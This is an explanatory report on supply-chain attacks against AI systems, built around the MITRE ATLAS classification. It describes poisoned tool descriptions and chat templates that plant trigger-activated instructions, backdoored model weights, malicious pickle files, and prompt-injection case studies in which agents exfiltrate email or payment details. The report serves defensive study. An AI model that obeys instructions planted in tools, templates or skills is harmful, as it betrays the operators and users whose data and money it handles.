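# Supply-chain compromise of AI systems: the MITRE ATLAS classification and continuous integrity checks

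## What is an AI system's supply chain, and what does it mean to compromise it?

An AI system's supply chain consists of the third-party components it uses and the services that deliver them. A component can be a model, a dataset, a software package, a container image, a hosted service or a tool that the model can call. Few organisations train a model from scratch or write all the software around it. Most download a trained model, buy or collect data to adapt it, install free software libraries, and rent what they do not want to run themselves.

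Definitions of an AI system's supply chain vary in scope. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, define it as the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves a system's models and data. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) defines it by the people involved, mainly the producers who publish models and the consumers who reuse them. The broadest definition is in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British white paper by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre that maps the chain from chips and firmware to the user interface.

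A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victim through a component the victim chose to use. The attacker alters the component, or the channel that delivers it, and the victim installs the result, so the attacker does not have to break into the victim's network. MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the places where this can happen, among them development tools, source code, update mechanisms and system images. It also describes "second-order" compromises, in which attackers use the access they gained from one component to alter another and so reach more victims. A compromise requires that somebody tampered with the component or built it to do harm, so an accidental flaw does not count, even if attackers exploit it. MITRE ATLAS, the sister catalogue for attacks on AI, lists the technique as AML.T0010. MITRE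 D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* defines it to cover hardware, data and its annotations, AI software and the model.

### The components of a company assistant

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave rules and supplier contracts, and can draft and send email for them. The company writes a modest amount of code itself and gets everything else from outside.

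| Component | What it contributes | Who controls it | What arrives with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, downloaded from a public site | The ability to read and write language | The model's publisher | The data and earlier models that went into it |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Examples that adapt the model to the company's tasks | The dataset's publisher and any firm that labelled it | Text from contributors whom the publisher never met |
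| Python packages | Code that loads the model and connects the parts | The maintainers of each package | The further packages that each one needs |
| Container image (a ready-made bundle of system files and libraries) | The environment in which the assistant runs | The image's publisher | Earlier images and everything installed in them |
| Hosted model service | A larger model for hard questions, reached over the network | The provider | The provider's own supply chain, out of the company's sight |
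| Email tool | Functions for searching and sending mail | The tool's developer, and whoever runs its server | A description that the model reads, and the tool's own packages |

The company holds copies of the base model, the dataset, the packages and the image, and can keep them unchanged, but it has no copy of the hosted model. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that if the provider replaces that model, the company can restore its own older components but often cannot request the older model. They give the example of GPT-4, whose accuracy on one test of recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog. The drop was not caused by an attack, but customers would have had just as little to inspect if it had been.

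Outsiders may have handled even a company's own data. MITRE D3FEND's *Data* describes an attacker who poisons a private dataset by changing the labels that an outside labelling service produces.

Much of the chain consists of components the company never chose. To measure this, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 packages as dependencies. Those packages need others, and following every link leads to 11,508. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages behind them another 309 million, or nearly four lines for every line in the projects an operator selects. This stack also covers data collection and training, so a small assistant would need far less. But the count omits some dependencies, such as GPU drivers that load only when the system runs.

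A model's supply chain also includes any models it was built from. A publisher may fine-tune an existing model, merge several models into one, or train a small model to imitate a large one, and the new model inherits properties from the originals. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe. Of these, 3,757 were referenced by at least one open-source project. The flagged models also turned up in 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 deployed applications. One flagged model, a small text-sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned derivatives, and five code repositories shipped it inside container images.

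A flagged file has a risky format or structure but isn't necessarily part of an attack, and a model's name can appear in source code that nobody runs. The study does show that a bad model could spread widely.

Companies often cannot see their whole AI supply chain. In a survey for a white paper by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its supply chain. Only 18 people answered, so the figure is an indication at best.

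### Registries, hashes and signatures

A registry is a service from which people download components. Hugging Face is a registry for models and datasets, PyPI for Python packages and npm for JavaScript packages. A publisher opens an account and uploads files under a name, and a user's software downloads the files by that name. Publishing is easy, which is why Hugging Face holds more than two million models, but it is also easy for attackers. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers both new malicious models and altered variants of existing ones. Files can also change from one download to the next if the software requests "the latest version".

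A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the value is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely, and there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The company can record the hash of the base model it tested, then compute the hash again later and compare the two. This check is reliable only if the recorded hash comes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash printed next to it.

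A digital signature links the hash to the publisher, which holds a private key that it keeps secret and a matching public key that it gives out. One of the definitions collected in *digital signature*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes signing as a hash function followed by a signature function. The publisher computes the file's hash and then transforms it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. However, someone who steals the private key can produce signatures that pass the same test.

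### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and safety

When people call a component "verified" they may mean any of four properties.

Integrity means the bytes have not changed since some reference point. The company downloads its base model from a mirror site, computes the hash and gets the value the publisher announced. If someone at the mirror had altered the model, the hashes would differ. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, warns that this check compares data only with its source, so it misses any change made before publication.

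Authenticity means that a component comes from the party named as its source. In 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, imitating a genuine part of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. People who installed it received exactly the bytes the attackers had uploaded, so the package had integrity even though it was not authentic.

Provenance means that a chronological record exists of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes, in line with NIST's definition of *provenance*. The assistant's container image can lack provenance even when it has integrity and authenticity. A known vendor may have signed the image, and the hash may match, but the image can combine several earlier images with packages from several sources, and no single file lists them all. The company then knows who supplied the image but has little idea what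 went into it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) compares choosing an undocumented model to buying food without knowing what is in it. The proposed equivalent of a food label is an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system.

Safety means that the component does no harm in the company's use of it. The email tool is safe if it sends the messages employees asked for to the people they named, and does nothing else with the messages.

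A component can have integrity, authenticity and provenance and still be unsafe. Suppose an honest and careful publisher announces the base model's hash, signs the file, and releases a full account of the training data and settings. Before the model was trained, however, an attacker planted examples in one of the public datasets, from which the model learned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The company finds that the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the training record is complete and true, but the model still misbehaves when the trigger appears.

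Repeating the training to check the published weights would not expose the attack either. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs of the same procedure yield different weights, because small variations in the order of the arithmetic accumulate over millions of steps. The hashes of two runs would therefore be expected to differ even if the publisher were honest.

Something similar happened to software packages in May 2026. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for building software, attackers ran their code inside the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and stole the credential it uses to publish packages. They released 84 malicious package files under TanStack's genuine identity, with valid provenance records that named the correct source repository and workflow. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the AI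 company Mistral's namespace. *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, by the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, reports that the attack reached the company the same day.

Strictly speaking, authenticity failed here, since nobody at TanStack approved those releases. But a user's software can only check the identity, and that check passed. SLSA attributes the failure to the build platform, which let one job contaminate another, and argues that a properly isolated platform would have blocked this route. Better provenance would therefore have helped in this case, though the same can't be said of the poisoned base model.

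The first three properties are still useful because they narrow down where harm can have entered. But developers do not always check even these. Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files that referred to flagged models and found no recurring pattern of code that verified where a model came from. Their sample contains only projects that use flagged models, so it may under-represent more careful developers.

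### Code and behaviour as payloads

The payload is the part of a compromised component that does the damage. It takes two forms, and the form determines which defences could detect it.

A code payload runs on the victim's machine like any other program. Early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to many model providers. The release sent cloud credentials and access keys out of the systems that installed it. Some model formats can also carry code. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A malware scanner can detect such payloads by searching a file for byte sequences from known malware and for instructions that start other programs or open network connections, or by running the file in isolation and monitoring its behavior. Scanners still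 miss some malicious code, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that malicious model files continue to get past the checks of popular sharing platforms.

A behaviour payload lies in a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, or in text that the model reads, and it contains no program. If the assistant's base model has a backdoor, the company's software loads and runs it exactly as it would a clean model, without opening strange connections or writing strange files. The harm comes when a trigger phrase appears in a supplier's message and the assistant, say, recommends paying an invoice that it would otherwise have questioned. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artifacts, such as scripts and container images, whose behaviour people can work out by reading them, from "trained" artifacts, whose behaviour can't be determined by inspection. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting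 Trust in Open-Source AI*, likewise call backdoored models nearly invisible to code review and static analysis. They write for a security vendor, Trend Micro, but the technical reason holds independently of their report.

Text can carry a payload because a language model may mistake information in its input for an instruction. The assistant reads the email tool's description to learn how to use the tool, and a sentence in that description could direct it to send copies of certain messages to another address. A malware scanner would treat that sentence as ordinary prose. The harm depends on how the model responds. If it complies, the mail leaves through a legitimate tool with permissions that the company granted.

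Some attacks are hard to classify as either code or behaviour. Attackers can hide fragments of conventional malware among a model's weights, but this payload is still code because another program must reassemble and run it. Some backdoors lie in a model's architecture, the layout of its computation, and specialised scanners look for these because the layout is readable. Ordinary scanning is least useful for learned weights and plain text.

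### Approval once, or verification throughout use

A company can approve a component once or keep verifying it for as long as it is in use. With one-time approval, somebody reviews and tests the email tool and adds it to a list, and the assistant relies on that decision from then on. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes how attackers exploit this. They publish something harmless, wait for people to adopt it and then push a malicious update, because a component often gets more scrutiny when a team first considers it than it does later. Continuous integrity checking means verifying components again at each load, update or use and at set intervals, and being able to block or withdraw them. For the assistant, this would mean recomputing the base model's hash at every start, comparing the email tool's description with the approved text before the model reads it, and putting fixed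 test questions to the hosted model, since the company has no file to hash. Recomputing a hash will never expose a model that was already malicious when it was approved, because its bytes have not changed. To catch such a model, the company needs new information, such as a fresh scanner result or a researcher's report, and a process for applying that information to components already in service.

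## How does MITRE ATLAS classify these attacks, and what do AML.T0048 and AML.T0065 denote?

MITRE ATLAS classifies an attack on an AI system's supply chain as AML.T0010, "AI Supply Chain Compromise". AML.T0048, "External Harms", denotes damage that an attack does outside the compromised system. AML.T0065, "LLM Prompt Crafting", denotes preparing a malicious prompt for a large language model (LLM). Both can occur in the same attack as a supply-chain compromise, but they are separate techniques.

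These numbers come from release 2026.07 of the MITRE ATLAS (2026) data file. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so later versions may differ.

### The catalogue and its maturity labels

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, opened the public site in June 2021. According to MITRE ATLAS (2021), the catalogue launched with 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies, and 14 of the tactics came from MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK.

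A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a specific form of a technique. Each level has its own ID format. For example, AML.TA0004 is the tactic Initial Access, AML.T0010 is a technique, and AML.T0010.003 is one of its sub-techniques.

MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK still overlap heavily. In ATLAS release 2026.07, all of the 16 tactics except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have a counterpart in ATT&CK. Many techniques, such as Phishing, also cross-reference ATT&CK. AML.T0010 does not, although ATT&CK has its own entry for supply-chain compromise. The definition of AML.T0010 covers "the unique portions of the AI supply chain", which leaves the ordinary portions to ATT&CK.

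That boundary is hard to apply to software. The AI Software sub-technique includes the packages that AI frameworks depend on, many of which are general-purpose libraries also used by websites and accounting programs. An analyst may reasonably record an attack on one of these libraries under both catalogues. ATT&CK is also expanding to cover AI. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) describes version 20, dated 13 October 2026, which adds techniques that target or use AI.

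Each ATLAS technique has a maturity label, which gives the level of evidence that attackers can use it or have used it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the three labels, which MITRE added in September 2025:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack by testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
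- Realized means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

A technique counts as "Realized" only if an attacker has used it, but the attack need not have succeeded. In July 2025, someone used a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions to add code to the Amazon Q extension for the editor VS Code. The code was meant to start an AI agent and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code in a release on 17 July, identified the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn the release by 25 July. According to Amazon's cloud division, a syntax error kept the code from running. MITRE ATLAS records this as an incident and cites it under the AI Software sub-technique as an example of a compromised legitimate package.

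The labels therefore do not measure how often attacks happen or how much damage they do, and neither does the size of the catalogue. By September 2025 the catalogue had grown to 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS, but much of that growth comes from organised effort. Cunningham and Dotter credit more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to one MITRE project with 16 participating companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Security firms also supply many of the case studies from their own research, and attacks that went unnoticed or unpublished have no entry.

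### AML.T0010 and its six sub-techniques

MITRE ATLAS defines AML.T0010 as gaining initial access to a system by compromising part of its AI supply chain. According to the definition, an attacker sometimes needs a second form of access to complete the attack. With a backdoored model, for example, someone still has to get the trigger into the model's input.

| Sub-technique of AML.T0010 | What the attacker alters | Maturity | Added |
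|---|---|---|---|
| .000 Hardware | The processors and devices on which models run | Feasible | 2021 |
| .001 AI Software | AI frameworks, development tools, the packages they depend on, configuration files and example notebooks | Realized | 2021 |
| .002 Data | Public datasets, or the labels that an outside firm produces for a private dataset | Realized | 2021 |
| .003 Model | A model that the victim downloads, usually to fine-tune it | Realized | 2021 |
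| .004 Container Registry | A container image in the victim's own registry, which the attacker overwrites under its existing name | Demonstrated | April 2024 |
| .005 AI Agent Tool | Tools for AI agents, including MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol | Realized | March 2026 |

Most components of the company assistant described earlier fit this scheme. Its base model belongs under .003, its fine-tuning dataset under .002, its Python packages under .001 and its email tool under .005. The container image is harder to classify because .004 describes an attacker who overwrites an image in the victim's registry. If the image was already malicious when the vendor published it, AI Software (.001) may fit better. The hosted model has no obvious place, since the Model sub-technique (.003) discusses open-source models that the victim downloads.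 An analyst might have to record a compromise at the hosting provider under AML.T0010 itself.

MITRE added AI Agent Tool (.005) on 30 March 2026, about six months after attackers had used a malicious email tool against real users. Before that date, analysts had to file such attacks under the general technique or under AI Software, so a count of incidents under .005 would miss them.

The "Feasible" label on Hardware is based only on research. A tampered chip is much harder to find than a malicious package, so the label does not show that hardware attacks are rare.

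### What AML.T0048 and AML.T0065 cover

ATLAS lists its 16 tactics in an order that roughly follows the course of an attack. LLM Prompt Crafting belongs to the second tactic, Resource Development, in which attackers prepare what they will need. Supply-chain compromise belongs to the third, Initial Access, and External Harms belongs to the last, Impact.

AML.T0048 applies when attackers use their access to a system to cause harm beyond it, whether to the organisation, its users or the general public. MITRE ATLAS divides this harm into financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, harm to users, and theft of AI intellectual property. It labels reputational harm Demonstrated and the other four Realized.

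If the assistant's backdoored base model persuades an employee to pay a false invoice, ATLAS classifies the compromised model as AML.T0010.003 and the lost money as AML.T0048.000, Financial Harm. An attacker could cause the same loss with a stolen password and no compromised component. If the company filed its supply-chain incidents under AML.T0048, it would mix them with every other attack that caused financial or reputational harm, and would leave out any compromise it caught before harm occurred.

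AML.T0065 describes attackers who use what they know about a generative AI system to write prompts that get past its defences. They may revise a prompt until it works reliably. They can then type it into a public chatbot, hide it in a web page that an agent will read, or put it in the description of a tool. Only the last involves a supply-chain compromise. Many supply-chain attacks need no prompt. For example, a Python package can copy passwords as soon as somebody installs it.

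### The techniques around AML.T0010

AML.T0010 covers how the attacker gains access. Other techniques cover how the attacker prepares the component and what the component does once it is in the system, so describing one attack normally requires several technique IDs.

| Technique | What it covers | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0011 User Execution | The victim loads, runs or otherwise uses a malicious component | Execution | Realized |
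| AML.T0018 Manipulate AI Model | Changing a model's weights, architecture or bundled files, or hiding malware in it | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Realized |
| AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Altering training data, labels or feedback to change what a model learns | Persistence | Realized |
| AML.T0060 Publish Hallucinated Entities | Registering a package, website or address that a language model invented | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
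| AML.T0109 AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | Publishing a legitimate component and later replacing it with a malicious version | Defense Evasion | Realized |
| AML.T0110 AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Putting malicious content in a tool's description, code or responses | Persistence | Realized |
| AML.T0111 AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation | Building up downloads, ratings and a credible history to win trust | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated |
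| AML.T0115 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Releasing a malicious dataset, model or agent tool where others will find it | Resource Development | Realized |

ATLAS classifies an attacker's upload of a poisoned model to a public registry as AML.T0115. AML.T0010.003, a sub-technique of AML.T0010, applies only once a company takes that model into its system.

Some sub-techniques have a lower label than their parent technique. Under AML.T0018, Embed Malware is Realized, while altering a model's weights, its architecture or the logic that builds its prompts is only Demonstrated. Real attackers have put malware in model files, but the evidence for changed model behaviour comes from exercises. Under AML.T0110, malicious code in a tool is Realized, a malicious description is Demonstrated, and malicious responses are Feasible. These differences may partly reflect what defenders can see, since stolen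 files leave more traces than a model that occasionally gives bad advice.

The entry for tool poisoning also excludes two cases. If a legitimate tool fetches a web page or document that contains malicious instructions, other techniques apply. If attackers use a tool's package only to deliver conventional malware, without changing how the tool works, MITRE ATLAS suggests calling it a malicious package or a software supply-chain compromise. The distinction affects the choice of defence, since reinstalling a clean version of the tool does not protect against a malicious document.

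### Two attacks step by step

Two ATLAS case studies show how the techniques combine. The first is the theft of emails through a fake tool for Postmark, a service that sends email for companies. Koi Research reported it, and MITRE ATLAS dates it to September 2025. The steps below are matched to the technique definitions, though another analyst might divide them differently.

1. The attacker registered the name "postmark-mcp" on npm and so posed as Postmark. This is Impersonation, AML.T0073.
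2. The attacker published working versions of the real tool until the package passed 1,000 downloads a week, which fits Reputation Inflation, AML.T0111.
3. A new version followed with malicious code in it. That is a rug pull, AML.T0109, and the release of a poisoned tool, AML.T0115.002.
4. Users upgraded, and the malicious version entered their systems. The supply-chain compromise, AML.T0010.005, happens at this point.
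5. When an agent sent an email, the tool's code added the attacker's address as a hidden recipient. The victim's use of the tool is AML.T0011.002, and the hidden code is AML.T0110.001.
6. The attacker received a copy of each message, which is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0086.

AML.T0065 is absent because the code ran whenever the tool sent mail, so the attacker did not need to manipulate a language model's output. AML.T0048 applies because the theft of users' private correspondence fits User Harm. If the attacker had used an intercepted invoice to defraud a customer, the loss would have been Financial Harm, but the case summary describes no fraud after the theft.

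In the second case, from January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant, now named OpenClaw, that people run on their own computers. Users can extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that they download from a registry named ClawdHub. O'Reilly wrote a prompt that would cause the assistant to run a command (AML.T0065) and published it inside a skill (AML.T0115.002). Users who downloaded the skill brought the compromised tool into their systems (AML.T0010.005). When they used the skill, the text acted as a prompt injection, an input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions (AML.T0051). The assistant then ran the command through its own tools (AML.T0053) and contacted O'Reilly's server.

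In the first eight hours, 16 users downloaded and ran the skill. O'Reilly used the access only to warn them, so the attack caused no external harm and AML.T0048 does not apply. An attacker could have sent malware by the same route.

AML.T0010.005 applies to the point of entry in both cases. AML.T0048 fits only the Postmark theft, and AML.T0065 fits only the ClawdBot test. The cases also need different checks. Reading the Postmark tool's new code could have revealed the extra recipient, whereas the ClawdBot skill carried its attack in text that the assistant would read.

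### Changed numbers and older mappings

Companies copy ATLAS numbers into incident reports, detection rules and risk registers, and those copies can go out of date. MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that also reproduces ATLAS techniques, still lists three that are missing from ATLAS release 2026.07: AML.T0019 (Publish Poisoned Datasets), AML.T0058 (Publish Poisoned Models) and AML.T0104 (Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool).

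AML.T0115 almost certainly absorbed all three. MITRE created it on 31 July 2026 with sub-techniques for datasets, models and AI agent tools, in that order. The agent tools sub-technique also repeats much of the old AML.T0104's wording, including its example of a tool registry. A copy that AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* archived for a 2026 study still contains Publish Poisoned Datasets, which is consistent with a recent change.

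| Older number | Apparent replacement in release 2026.07 |
|---|---|
| AML.T0019 Publish Poisoned Datasets | AML.T0115.000 Datasets |
| AML.T0058 Publish Poisoned Models | AML.T0115.001 Models |
| AML.T0104 Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | AML.T0115.002 AI Agent Tools |

A changed definition is harder to notice than a missing number, because looking up the number doesn't produce an error. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* gives the earlier definition of AML.T0110, which covers harmless tools that an agent already uses and an attacker then corrupts. The July 2026 definition also includes tools that were malicious when first published. Reports from before and after the change can therefore use AML.T0110 for different sets of attacks, and a rise in the count could come from the new wording alone.

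Technique names also change. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* uses the older name for AML.T0020 and limits its definition to changes in the data or its labels. The current version, Training Data Poisoning, adds manipulation of feedback and of how data is collected. An older copy of MITRE ATLAS in MISP, a threat-sharing platform, also uses a former name for AML.T0001 and refers to "ML" attacks where MITRE now writes "AI".

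Even the official file for release 2026.07 contains a wrong number. Its entry on using stolen web cookies links the technique Steal Web Session Cookie to AML.T0103, which is the number for Deploy AI Agent. The correct number is AML.T0113. It is safest to record a technique's number, name and release together, because a mismatch then shows that the reference needs checking.

Numbers from other classifications do not match ATLAS numbers either. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models. Its LLM10:2025 is Unbounded Consumption, the risk that requests use up too much computing power or money, which is unrelated to AML.T0010. OWASP's entries are risks to the application, whereas ATLAS techniques are attackers' actions, so a single OWASP entry can correspond to several ATLAS techniques. For Unbounded Consumption,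 these include Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) and Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034).

### Which mitigations ATLAS offers

Release 2026.07 of MITRE ATLAS contains 37 mitigations, or recommended defences. Three mention the supply chain in their descriptions: Code Signing, AI Bill of Materials and User Training. Several others are directly relevant to it. MITRE assigns each mitigation to phases in the life of an AI system, which give a good indication of whether the measure is one-off or recurring, although MITRE does not classify them that way itself.

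| Mitigation | What it asks for | Phases | One-off or recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.M0014 Verify AI Artifacts | Check the hash of every AI artifact | Planning, data preparation, model building | Mainly one-off |
| AML.M0016 Vulnerability Scanning | Scan model files and software dependencies | Data preparation, model building | Mainly one-off |
| AML.M0023 AI Bill of Materials | List everything that went into the system | Planning, data preparation, model building | Mainly one-off |
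| AML.M0025 Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Record where datasets came from and every change to them | Planning, data preparation | Updated with each change |
| AML.M0013 Code Signing | Verify signatures so that untrusted code cannot run | Deployment | Recurring if the system checks at every start |
| AML.M0007 Sanitize Training Data | Find and remove poisoned data | Planning, data preparation, maintenance | Recurring for models that keep learning |
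| AML.M0008 Validate AI Model | Test for backdoors and watch for unexplained changes | Evaluation, maintenance | Recurring |
| AML.M0024 AI Telemetry Logging | Log inputs, outputs, tool use and installation commands | Deployment, maintenance | Recurring |
| AML.M0035 AI Red Team | Simulate attacks on the whole system | All | Recurring |
| AML.M0018 User Training | Teach developers about supply-chain risks and malicious artifacts | All | Recurring |

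ATLAS places hash checking only in the phases before deployment. A company could follow the entry, verify its base model while building the assistant, and never compute the hash again. It would then miss a change to the file on its own server a month later. ATLAS doesn't forbid repeating the check, but the listed phases don't include it. Scanning has the same gap, even though a scanner that found nothing in March may recognise the same file as malicious in June.

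The gap is larger for agent tools. ATLAS recommends limiting a tool's permissions, isolating it, validating its inputs and outputs, and asking a person to approve important actions. These measures could limit what a malicious tool does. But none of the 37 descriptions recommends comparing a tool's current description with the one that was approved, even though ATLAS gives the rug pull its own technique number and labels it Realized.

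The mitigations are also advice without test results, measured detection rates or costs, and a link between a defence and a technique would mean only that MITRE considers the defence relevant. According to the Code Signing entry, for example, enforcing signatures can prevent supply-chain compromise. This is true when an outsider alters a file after the publisher has signed it. But in the TanStack attack of May 2026, the attackers released malicious packages under the publisher's genuine identity with valid provenance records, so checking who had published them would not have stopped the installation.

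## How can a downloaded model file attack the system that loads it?

A downloaded model file can run an attacker's code when software loads it, or add hidden instructions to the text that the model reads. A company can also download the wrong model because the name it requests now belongs to someone else.

### What a model download contains

A model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, a folder that records every version of its files. The weights usually take up most of the space, but several smaller parts also affect what happens when somebody uses the model.

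| Part | Purpose | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers that training set | Run code during loading, in some file formats |
| Configuration | Describes the model's size and layout | Direct the loading software to the attacker's code |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens, the units that the model reads | Change which tokens the model receives |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation into the single text that the model expects | Insert hidden instructions |
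| Python code | Implements designs that the standard software lacks | Run any command |
| Model card | Describes the model to people | Persuade users to run a harmful script |

Many repositories contain no Python code, and loading software normally runs a repository's code only if the user allows it. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, the setting that allows it is `trust_remote_code`. Nguyen and colleagues found projects that turned it on in the same call that loaded a flagged model. A developer who does this lets the model's publisher run programs on the developer's machine, whatever format the weights are in.

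### Why loading a pickle file can run code

To save a model, a program has to turn Python objects in memory into a sequence of bytes. Pickle, a module built into Python, does this by writing instructions for rebuilding the objects, so loading the file means carrying out those instructions. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. A machine-learning framework such as PyTorch opens the model file and finds the pickle instructions, often inside an archive such as a ZIP file.
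2. A small interpreter reads the instructions in order. Some of them name a Python function or class, which the interpreter imports.
3. Other instructions supply the values that the function will work on.
4. A further instruction makes the interpreter call the function with those values.
5. At the stop instruction, the interpreter returns the finished object, which becomes part of the model.

In a harmless file, these functions rebuild arrays of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply the command. The interpreter then runs the command at step 4, before anyone asks the model a question. The command has the same access as the program that loads the model, so on the company's server it might be able to read the assistant's email credentials. The Next Web (2026) describes malicious models that give the attacker remote control of the machine,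 steal credentials or download more malware.

The attack can be a very small part of the file. Qin and colleagues traced the loading of one malicious model from Hugging Face and recorded 258 interpreter states. Only two concerned the malicious call, and the rest came from ordinary steps in rebuilding the model.

One defence is a restricted loader, which lets the interpreter use only functions on an approved list. According to the blog Hive Security, PyTorch's loading function has worked this way by default since version 2.6. However, some harmless models need functions outside the list. *PickleBall* (2025) presents a restricted loader with a separate list for each type of model. The loader blocked every malicious model in its test, but Qin and colleagues report that it also failed to load 51 of 252 harmless ones. Of those 51, 36 were YOLO models, a popular family for recognising objects in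 images. Developers whose models won't load may be tempted to turn the restriction off.

Restricted loading can also fail if the framework itself has security flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) identified vulnerabilities that let a model file open a command shell when loaded with Keras or Skops, two libraries for building or sharing models.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves in place

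The safetensors file format stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes. It has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the attack described above does not work through it. If the company loads its base model from a safetensors file, it no longer has to judge whether a pickle file's instructions are harmless.

Converting a model to safetensors doesn't change how its weights behave, so any backdoor in them remains. Conversion also leaves the rest of the repository unchanged, including the Python code, configuration and chat template, any of which may be malicious.

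Many publishers also still use pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), including files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Old formats also persist when developers build on existing models. Nguyen and colleagues found that only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from the flagged text-sentiment classifier used safetensors. The others kept the original's older format.

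### How a chat template can hide instructions

A language model reads a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, in which special markers show where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's own replies begin. The chat template is a small program that builds this sequence each time somebody uses the model. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language that supports conditions and loops.

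GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template in a single file. Qin and colleagues count it among the safer, data-based formats because loading it doesn't require running pickle instructions. But the chat template is still a program, and software runs it on every request.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker downloads a legitimate GGUF file, adds a condition to the template and uploads the result under another account. The condition checks whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template places the attacker's instruction at the start of the sequence, ahead of the operator's instructions. If it doesn't, the template's output is identical to the original's. The addition took fewer than ten lines,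 and templates can run to hundreds.

In the company assistant, the trigger could be a common phrase such as "supplier contract". An employee who typed it would see only the question and the answer, but the model would also have read an instruction, such as one to recommend a particular supplier. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same weakness and notes that an attacker can insert text before either the user's message or the system's instructions.

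Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models from seven families. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, while answers to ordinary questions did not measurably decline. When they tested models acting as agents on one benchmark, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases for one model and 61% for another, but in only 19% for a third, whose way of reasoning interfered with the attack. In a separate demonstration, a web-browsing agent sent a user's payment details to the researchers.

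Filters against prompt injection did little to help because they look for hostile text in users' messages and in documents that the agent retrieves. The template instead writes the malicious instruction into the prompt before the model processes any user content, in a position that the model treats as authoritative. One defence reduced the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks.

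A check of the weights alone would find nothing wrong, because the attacker never changed them. A hash of the whole GGUF file would differ from the original's, but the company often has no original to compare it with. Model developers typically publish full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed GGUF versions that most people run, so the developer's published hash won't match the volunteer's file even if the volunteer is honest.

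Hugging Face's scans did not flag the malicious files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The scans look for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions and similar threats, and they treat a chat template as plain text. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

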